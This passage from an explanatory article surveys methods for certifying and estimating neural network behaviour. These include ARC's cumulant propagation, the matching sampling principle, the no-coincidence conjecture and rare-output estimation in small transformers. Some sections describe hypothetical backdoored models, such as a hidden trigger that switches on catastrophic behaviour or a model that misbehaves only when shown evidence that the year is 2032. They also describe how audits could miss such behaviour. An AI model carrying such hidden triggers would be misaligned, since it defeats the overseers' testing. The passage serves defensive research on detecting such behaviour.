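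The verifier can also prove that some features stay among the strongest 20. It finds the lowest score a feature can have anywhere in the box and counts how many other features could reach that score. If fewer than 20 can, the feature must stay in the top 20. Only two or three of the 20 features pass this test, and retraining raised the number only slightly.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to the model, which is itself sensitive to paraphrases. The proof method may also lower the number. It allows every competing feature to reach its highest score at once, which a single sentence might never cause, and it includes activations in the box that no sentence produces. The other 17 or 18 features may therefore be more stable than the method can prove.

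### One layer at a time

The certificates also depend on boxes that Ladner and Althoff build from samples. To get the box for layer 6, they run the model on a set of paraphrases and record the activations at that layer. They don't prove that every paraphrase produces activations inside the box, so the certificate wouldn't apply to a new paraphrase whose activations fall outside it.

A full proof would start from the set of all allowed inputs and carry it forward through each attention layer and MLP. Verifiers can do this in principle, but the sets soon become too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose choosing a box for each layer and proving that every point in one box maps into the next. Together with a certified error at each layer, these proofs would cover every input in the starting set.

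At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them could greatly increase the certified error. In the test with equal changes, raising the allowed change fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the retrained stand-in's certified error by about 190. For future work, Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation for the verifier or retraining parts of the language model so that its activations vary less.

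### Turning a crosscoder into a performance proof

In March 2025, Gross described to AXRP a plan that would use a feature dictionary to prove a bound on a language model's average loss over a dataset. The proof would go through the following steps:

1. Train a crosscoder on the activations from all layers, and record which features are active at each token of the dataset and how strongly.
2. Rebuild the last layer's activations from these features and convert them into predictions. This gives the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect, without running the layers in between.
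3. Rebuild the first layer's activations and measure how far they are from the true ones.
4. Bound how much this distance, together with the crosscoder's other errors, could change the model's output.

The first step takes a lot of computation but doesn't count towards the proof's length. The fourth step is the difficult one, because tracing the errors separately for each example would take as much work as running the model on the whole dataset. Gross therefore wanted to trace them once per feature and add up the results, which is valid only if features don't interact inside the network.

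This assumption can fail at a ReLU neuron. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the neuron's input and another subtracts 1. Separately, they produce outputs of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but together they produce 0. If the second feature subtracts only 0.1, the true output is 0.9, and the error falls to 0.1. Changing a ReLU's input by some amount changes its output by at most that amount, so if one feature dominates at a neuron, the proof can keep that feature's contribution and treat the others as a small error.

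To find out which feature dominates, the proof has to compare features in pairs. If 100 features were active and the proof handled each one separately, it would have to count the other 99 as errors at their greatest possible strength. The number of model runs needed to compare pairs is roughly the square of the number of features, so a crosscoder with 10,000 features would need about 100 million. The proof is shorter than brute force only if the dataset has more examples than that. If useful bounds need nearly as many features as examples, as Gross expected, the pairwise comparison would take far longer than brute force.

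The project began by testing the crosscoders themselves. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used them on a language model with 33 million parameters to repeat an Anthropic study of how features change during fine-tuning. The final paper, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, gives a formula for the interaction error in an MLP layer but leaves attention and layer normalization to future work. It describes a non-vacuous proof for the model as something that fully understanding these interactions would make possible, so the plan remains unfinished. For now, the paper uses the formula as a training penalty, as a way to explore features, and as a possible part of a system for detecting unusual behaviour.

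### From a faithful stand-in to the model's behaviour

A proof about a stand-in can carry over to the model if the error between them is small enough. In one test, Hadad and colleagues required all ten logits of a digit-classification circuit to stay within 4 of the network's. If someone also proved that the circuit's highest logit exceeds every other by more than 8 throughout the input region, the network would have to choose the same class there. But α,β-CROWN had already bounded the full network and the circuit together to prove that their logits were this close. Verifying the network directly would be a smaller problem, so the circuit doesn't shorten the proof.

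The same argument is harder to make for a dictionary at one layer, because the layers after it can magnify the error. An error of 50 in each of GPT-2's 768 activation values could move the whole vector by 50 × √768 ≈ 1,400. The current certificates would almost certainly give a vacuous bound on the model's output.

Even a perfectly accurate dictionary would leave questions about what the model does. The certificate covers the features' numerical values but not their labels, which are another language model's guesses. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a dictionary may lack a feature for something unsafe, so an auditor would never see it. Proving that a correctly labelled feature stays active, such as one for dangerous biology, doesn't show whether the model refuses the request. That would take a further proof about how the later layers use the feature, covering all the requests that matter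 and not just paraphrases of one sentence.

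## Estimating a random network's average output without running it

Certificates for circuits and dictionaries, like compact proofs, weaken over many layers because a proof has to allow for small unexplained errors adding up in the worst way. ARC instead treats such errors as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, which gives an estimate rather than a proof. In May 2026, ARC researchers used this approach to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. For wide networks with few layers, the method took far less computation than running the network on samples.

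### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y].

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

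The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. A more serious risk is that the two events are related in a way nobody has noticed. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for an unnoticed relationship. The two events are also related for twin primes, but in a way that makes pairs more likely. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

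The same default works for long computations. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. If the inputs to each of its operations are independent, every intermediate value is close to uniformly random, and so are the output bits. From this, Christiano and colleagues estimate a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros, though there are far too many inputs (2²⁵⁶) to check by trying them all.

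Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a statement and any number of arguments and always returns a best guess, which can change as arguments are added. A proof checker, by contrast, returns "unknown" if the proof it is given fails. The researchers list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof it is given. They know of no estimator that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

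Without a proof, an estimate can be wrong, and adding a valid argument can make it worse, whereas adding valid steps to a proof never makes a true bound false. Suppose an estimate contains two unnoticed errors, +5 and −5, which cancel. Correcting only one of them leaves the estimate off by 5. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the estimation method is usually accurate.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

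Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) provide such evidence for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (This project is separate from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' work on group multiplication.) The networks are MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The researchers draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training ReLU networks, and then keep the weights fixed. The input consists of n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs, given a particular network's weights.

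For a single neuron, the average has an exact formula. Suppose the neuron's input Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Half the time Z is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. The other half of the time, its output averages about 0.8σ. The overall mean is

E[ReLU(Z)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

Sampling would need about 21,000 draws to bring the typical error down to 1% of this value.

The formula applies directly to the first hidden layer. Each neuron there computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so Z is exactly normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is close to 2, so σ is about 1.41 and the neuron's mean output is about 0.56. In a network with only one hidden layer, multiplying each neuron's mean by its output weight and adding the results gives the network's exact average output.

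Approximation begins at the second layer, where each neuron adds up ReLU outputs instead of normal inputs. A sum of many weakly related terms is still close to normal, so a reasonable step is to find its mean and variance and treat it as normal. Its mean m is usually no longer zero, and the formula becomes

E[ReLU(Z)] ≈ mΦ(m/σ) + (σ/√(2π)) exp(−m²/(2σ²)),

where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

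Finding the variance takes more work. If h₁, …, hₙ are the outputs of the first layer and w₁, …, wₙ are the weights of a neuron in the second, the variance of that neuron's input is the sum of wⱼwₖ Cov(hⱼ, hₖ) over all pairs j and k. The covariance Cov measures how much two quantities vary together, and it isn't zero here because all the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs. The calculation therefore has to track the covariance of every pair of neurons in each layer, as well as the means. The effect of a weight matrix on both can be computed exactly, but the effect of the ReLU has to be approximated.

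### Higher cumulants and repeated neurons

Means and covariances are the first two orders of a series of quantities called cumulants. The definition of covariance is

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so the presumption of independence amounts to setting an unknown covariance to zero. A third-order cumulant is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances leave unexplained, and for a single variable it measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a normal distribution. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, tracks the cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest. A higher K means that the calculation accounts for more of the relationships between neurons before falling back on the default.

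The table shows what this involves at a width of 256. The error is the average squared error for a fixed depth, up to a constant factor.

| Highest order K | What the calculation adds | Entries in the largest table | Error shrinks with width as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | Covariances | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | Third-order cumulants | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Fourth-order cumulants | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

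For the third order and above, Wu and colleagues write the largest table as a combination of smaller ones and keep it in that form through every layer. This reduces the amount of calculation by a factor of about n without changing the result.

The errors in the last column shrink only if the calculation takes special care when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. A neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, is the simplest case. For two neurons whose inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 2 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

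c/4 + c²/(8π) + smaller terms.

For two different neurons in the first layer, c is typically about 2/√n, which is 0.125 at a width of 256. The first term is then 0.031 and the second is 0.0006, so dropping everything after the first term causes an error of about 2%. This error shrinks as the network gets wider. But for a neuron paired with itself, c is the variance, which is 2. The first term then gives 0.5, while the true variance of the output is 0.68, an error of 27% at any width.

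The variances also matter more than the covariances. The next layer multiplies each covariance by a product of two weights, which can have either sign, so the covariances' contributions largely cancel. It multiplies each variance by a squared weight, which is never negative, so errors in the variances add up.

Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. To get a variance, they compute the average of ReLU(Z)² directly, which has an exact formula when Z is normal. They do the same with higher powers for cumulants in which a neuron appears three or more times. When K is odd, they also track a single total from the next order up. For K = 1, this total is the sum of all the variances, which the calculation needs to get a value for σ. When they removed these two adjustments as a test, the error stopped shrinking with width.

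### What the theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about the average error of this method. It fixes the number of hidden layers and assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. For weights θ drawn at random as above and a tolerance ε, the method returns an estimate G(θ, ε) for each output such that

average over θ of (G(θ, ε) − true mean)² = O(ε²).

Here O(ε²) means at most a constant times ε² once the network is wide enough. The method runs in time O(n/ε²) if ε² is no larger than about 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Sampling reaches the same error in time O(n²/ε²), because it needs about 1/ε² samples and each one takes about n² steps. The method is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. For larger ε², the theorem guarantees only that the method is at least as fast as sampling.

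When K = 2, the method carries a table of covariances through each weight matrix. This takes about n³ steps per matrix, as many as running n samples through that layer. The squared error shrinks as 1/n², and sampling needs about n² samples to match that. At a width of 256, ignoring constant factors, the method matches the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples with the computation of a few hundred.

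Those constants depend on the depth, and the theorem doesn't specify their size, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular width, such as 256. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect that with more effort the proof would extend to most activation functions.

The theorem is about the average squared error over random networks. If that average is s, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 100s, but the calculation doesn't show whether a particular network is in that 1%. The theorem doesn't apply to weights that came from training or from an adversary, because they are not a random draw.

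Unlike the calculation, sampling provides an error estimate for the particular network being studied. Its average squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples, whatever the weights are, and the spread of the samples shows roughly how large that variance is. For a single wide random network, though, the calculation will usually be more accurate for the same amount of computation.

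### Results at a width of 256

The theorem gives no figures for real widths, so Wu and colleagues measured the error directly. They used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, drawing the weights at random five times for each setting. They ran about 17 billion samples through the networks to find the true averages.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, their best versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, the best versions were 10 to 100 times better. With 8, the method did worse than sampling at the highest order they tried, K = 4. They also compared it with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do. Quasi-Monte Carlo was 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling, so it doesn't account for the gains at 2 and 4 layers.

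The errors shrank with width as the theory predicts, although the theorem doesn't formally cover ReLUs. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar.

The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K. If the error grows this way, doubling the depth would double the squared error at K = 1 but multiply it by 16 at K = 4. This would explain why the highest order lost the most accuracy at 8 layers. It would also mean that width has to grow in proportion to depth to keep the same accuracy.

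The comparison counts FLOPs, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues' count also excludes the repeated work caused by storing symmetric tables in full. The factor of 1,000 is therefore not yet a saving in practice, though better software could probably remove much of the difference.

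### Rare events

The method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events, which are also why ARC is pursuing it. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a 4-hidden-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that that input exceeds 3. They ran the method with K = 3 on 205 random networks and grouped the results by the true probability.

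Each estimate took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, an event with a probability far below 1 in 5,695 will usually not occur, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The calculation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. A set of 5,695 samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time. The calculation outperformed every alternative Wu and colleagues tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

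It can do this because it estimates the whole distribution of the neuron's input and calculates the tail probability from that, so no sample has to land in the tail. For example, if the input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65, it exceeds 3 with a probability of about 2 in a million. However, the tail probability is sensitive to small errors. With a standard deviation of 0.70, it would be about 9 in a million, so an 8% error in the standard deviation would make the estimate wrong by a factor of more than four. Keeping the estimate's error below 30% therefore requires quite accurate cumulants.

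The 30% is again an average over random networks with similar probabilities, and it concerns events in the tail of a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A hidden switch in a network that fires on one input in a million may not show up in the means and covariances, because it hardly affects them.

### Training on an estimate

The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so an engineer can train a network to lower the estimated loss without running it on any examples. Wu and colleagues tried this with a random "teacher" network of width 16 and a "student" of width 8, each with 4 hidden layers. The student learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples at a similar number of FLOPs per step. They suggest the method may be less efficient because the student's weights stop being random once training starts, so the guarantees no longer hold.

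The main aim is to make very rare dangerous events less likely, not to match ordinary training. Ordinary training may never sample such an event, in which case it doesn't train the network to avoid it. Training on an estimate could lower the event's probability without ever producing an example. The experiment with the student network didn't test this, since its loss was only the ordinary difference between the two networks' outputs.

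### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these algorithms in a contest that opened with a warm-up round in late May 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows and says it is confident that somebody can improve them significantly. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean output of each neuron within a fixed budget of FLOPs. AIcrowd allows any method, including sampling, and ranks entries by their squared error at the last layer. Entries that use less than the full budget score better, up to a limit.

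Phase 1 used networks with a width of 256 and 32 hidden layers, four times as deep as the networks on which the fourth-order method had already fallen behind. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which had a 17 October 2026 deadline, the organisers changed the width to 1,024 and the depth to 16 to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which is also the ratio in Wu and colleagues' networks with 4 hidden layers. If the conjecture about depth is right, cumulant methods should be competitive in Phase 2.

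In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, contestant skye_nygaard (2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that runs the network on a fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Even spacing works well because multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Only the input's direction matters, and a fixed set can cover the directions more evenly than random draws. Another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), compiled the published entries in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* with help from a language model. The table compares some of these entries' scores, where lower is better.

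| Method | Entrant | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Reference | 6.47 |
| Evenly spread inputs | skye_nygaard | 1.55 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a correction calculated from the weights | Team Puffi | 0.91 |
| Calculation from the weights, without running the network | Team Puffi | 16.5 |

At this depth, Team Puffi's pure calculation did about 2.6 times worse than ordinary sampling. But in a test on 30 networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's published method at third order and 48% lower than at fourth order, and it took far less computation than the fourth-order version. It keeps the fourth-order cumulants only in compressed form, and uses some coefficients that the team fitted on 160 other networks.

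Calculation also helped when combined with sampling. For their best entry in the table, Team Puffi calculated the mean activations at layer 9, where the errors are still small, and compared them with the means in their sample. They used the difference, which showed how unrepresentative the sample was, to correct the result at layer 32. This lowered the final error by 17.6% on average and improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks.

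In another result from the census, a participant tested an estimator that was given the true means and covariances at every layer and treated the activations as normally distributed. It would have scored 0.55 on the table's scale, better than every entry in the table. Treating activations as normal therefore adds little error at any single layer. Most of the pure calculation's error at 32 layers probably comes from small mistakes in the tracked quantities that grow through the network, much as error bounds do in proofs.

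These scores are from the public leaderboard, but the prizes depend on a rerun with new networks. AIcrowd had not finished that rerun for Phase 1 when it launched Phase 2. The published entries are also a biased sample. The first edition of the census, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who examined 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. Some undisclosed method may have done better than any in the table.

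### Whether calculation can always beat sampling

Wide random networks are a favourable case for calculation, and ARC has also asked whether calculation can beat sampling in general. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on a precise version of this question in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N with N samples, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. They conjectured that for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic estimate has squared errors that fall just fast enough for the corresponding sum to be finite. They found such estimates for several problems, including the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

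The general conjecture is very likely false. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, and ARC checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to use the conjecture as a purely formal test for good mechanistic estimates, so that AI systems could search for them without anyone defining "mechanistic". The test would have been imperfect even if the conjecture were true, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it although they only run the computation on well-chosen inputs. The counterexample doesn't affect the results for wide random networks. It also leaves open the weaker matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), which only requires a mechanistic estimate to do as well as sampling.

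## From random networks to trained ones

Treating unexplained terms as unrelated works for random networks because their weights have no learned structure. Training adds structure, and an estimate that misses it can be wrong by a large factor. ARC therefore gives the calculation a second input, called advice, which describes that structure.

### Three rare conditions

Neyman and colleagues imagine a program that inspects a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Suppose it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

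10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the whole system to see a single catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs, but each condition would then occur only about once, so the estimate would be crude. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error in the product would fall to about 17%.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger switched on all three, each would still hold for one input in a million, but all three would also hold together for one input in a million. The estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion, and estimating each condition separately would not reveal the error. An engineer therefore needs a reason, based on the structure of the model and the program, to treat the conditions as independent.

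### The matching sampling principle

Neyman and colleagues conjecture that, with the right advice, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling that uses the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. To state it precisely, let M(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a random context, such as the topic of a request. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. Sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of Var(M(c, x))/N, where the variance is over x.

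According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that works for all settings of θ, provided it receives suitable advice π. The advice can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every N, the estimator must meet three requirements:

1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for N runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with N runs.
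3. It is mechanistic.

The context prevents the advice from simply containing the network's average output. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average, and that is far too many averages to list in advice the size of a network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator must not rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, unless the advice contained a reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

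Neyman and colleagues argue for the principle with a circuit that has 100 true-or-false inputs. A simple calculation predicts that it outputs TRUE half the time, but the actual figure is 49%, which about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true with probability 1/8, but treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. Advice that identifies the shared input corrects the estimate without running the circuit. Another possible cause is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice is then a list of those ten inputs, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations.

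In the second case, an estimator with time for only 512 combinations would do only slightly better than sampling, so the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling for every possible network will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

For rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling tells us nothing useful without that improvement. If an event has probability p, the squared error of sampling averages about p/N, while an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p². Zero is therefore at least as accurate as sampling whenever p is below about 1/N. An estimator could meet the accuracy requirement for the 10⁻¹⁸ catastrophe, at any feasible N, by returning zero.

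### Advice as an interpretation

Like an interpretation in a compact proof, advice supplies facts about the network that would take too long to rediscover from the weights, but nobody has to understand the advice. Neyman and colleagues expect advice to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as unreadable. They describe their goal as algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial human understanding that most interpretability researchers aim for.

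The estimator also doesn't have to check the advice, so wrong advice can push its estimate in either direction, whereas a wrong interpretation in a compact proof can only weaken the bound, as with the labels in the group-multiplication verifier. Neyman and colleagues accept unchecked advice because some true advice may have no short justification. For example, if a training procedure tried many random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output, the advice could include that fact, but a program reading only the final weights couldn't confirm it.

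The principle is that good advice exists, but the advice is useful only if someone can find it. In a second version, called "train and explain", an explaining algorithm tracks the training run and builds the advice as the weights change. It may use at most a fixed multiple of the computation used in training. If it used the same amount, the total computation would double, which Neyman and colleagues consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The accuracy requirement in this version is an average over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts.

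ARC has partly worked out one trained case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable here because training can make the higher-order cumulants the largest. Neyman and colleagues instead approximate the network by a polynomial and supply its coefficients as advice. They believe an explaining algorithm could learn the coefficients during training. The remaining difficulty is summing the very long series that turns these coefficients into an average output.

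### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that suitable advice always exists comes from a broader idea, the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a network maps each 20-bit input to a 10-bit output and never outputs ten zeros. A random function would output ten zeros for about 2²⁰/2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, and the chance that it never would is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. According to the principle, such a result must have a reasonably short explanation in the network's structure.

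ARC turned this into a mathematical claim, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, about random reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, state a version for neural networks. Let P be a property that a random network would have only by an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which reads a network and a piece of advice, such that

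- for every network with property P, some advice of moderate length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random networks, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" and "moderate" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The conjecture doesn't include a method for finding the advice.

V can accept a network that lacks P, so it is not a sound verifier. The second condition also covers only random networks. Someone could design a network that lacks P, along with advice that makes V accept it, without contradicting the conjecture. So even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees that explanations exist for surprising behaviour, but not that an accepted explanation is correct.

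Researchers need a baseline for what random networks do before they can call a behaviour a coincidence. Dunbar and Aaronson study when a very wide random network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using a physics-style approximation, they find that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. The ReLU averages about 0.4, but subtracting that average makes it meet the condition. The remaining dependence shrinks only in proportion to one over the width, so making it exponentially small may take an exponentially wide network. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

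### Rare outputs of small language models

The most direct experiments on trained networks are in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). They used transformers with one, two and four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The "catastrophe" was that a chosen token got the highest logit. Inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently.

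Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, suppose the model outputs the target token exactly when its input ends in a certain word, which has a probability of one in a million. If the engineer makes that word appear half the time and counts each hit as two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but a few runs are enough to find the word. One method raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tends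 to raise the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs with a high target logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation vector into a part along one direction, chosen for its effect on the target token, and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It uses sorting to count the combinations that produce the target without checking each one.

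Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

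This ranking depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Importance sampling returns zero when it finds no example. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real catastrophe.

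Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate them. They also added a method that works in stages, at each stage keeping the activations closest to producing the target and making altered copies of them. If a tenth survive at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method scored best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tended to overestimate.

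The staged method replaces one assumption with another, because it generates activations from a fitted distribution with heavy tails. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in those tails. Every extrapolation method has this problem, since the samples come from the bulk of the distribution and the answer depends on the unsampled tails.

These experiments are only a weak test of ARC's approach. Quadratic logit decomposition works with sampled activations at the last layer, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, Hilton (2025) said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The inputs were also random strings of tokens, and a single token is an unrealistic stand-in for a catastrophe because an engineer could filter it out.

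Wu and Hilton still see a reason to look beyond importance sampling, which only works if a search can find inputs that trigger the event. Such a search would fail on SHA-256, because nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the presumption of independence still gives the probability of that output. Hilton's example for AI is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge convincing news articles, but they could randomise the details they can't get right, such as the president's name, and look inside the model. If three neurons each activate when a different detail is correct, and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an estimator could detect the danger without any input that activates all three.

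### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, so few that explaining them fully might seem easy. The networks ARC has studied most are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step.

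The smallest trained network discussed has two neurons and ten weights, and takes two numbers as input. An ideal version would store x₁ − x₀ in one neuron if it is positive and x₀ − x₁ in the other if that is positive, which is enough to tell which number is smaller. The trained network nearly does this, but in some regions it gives the two numbers weights that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when the numbers are almost equal. These mistakes fill two thin wedges of the plane, which together make up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is close to the measured error rate and takes only a few operations to compute, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

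ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete by measuring, in bits, how surprising the facts it relies on are. For this network the total is about 40 bits. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparison of coefficients in four regions for 4, and the near-equality in the other two regions for 22. ARC considers the explanation complete because it thinks training plausibly had to supply about that much information to make the network work.

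The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. This approach failed on a network with 432 weights, 16 neurons and ten input numbers. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for features instead. It found that some neurons approximately track the largest number so far, and others the largest with one number left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it is right 99% of the time.

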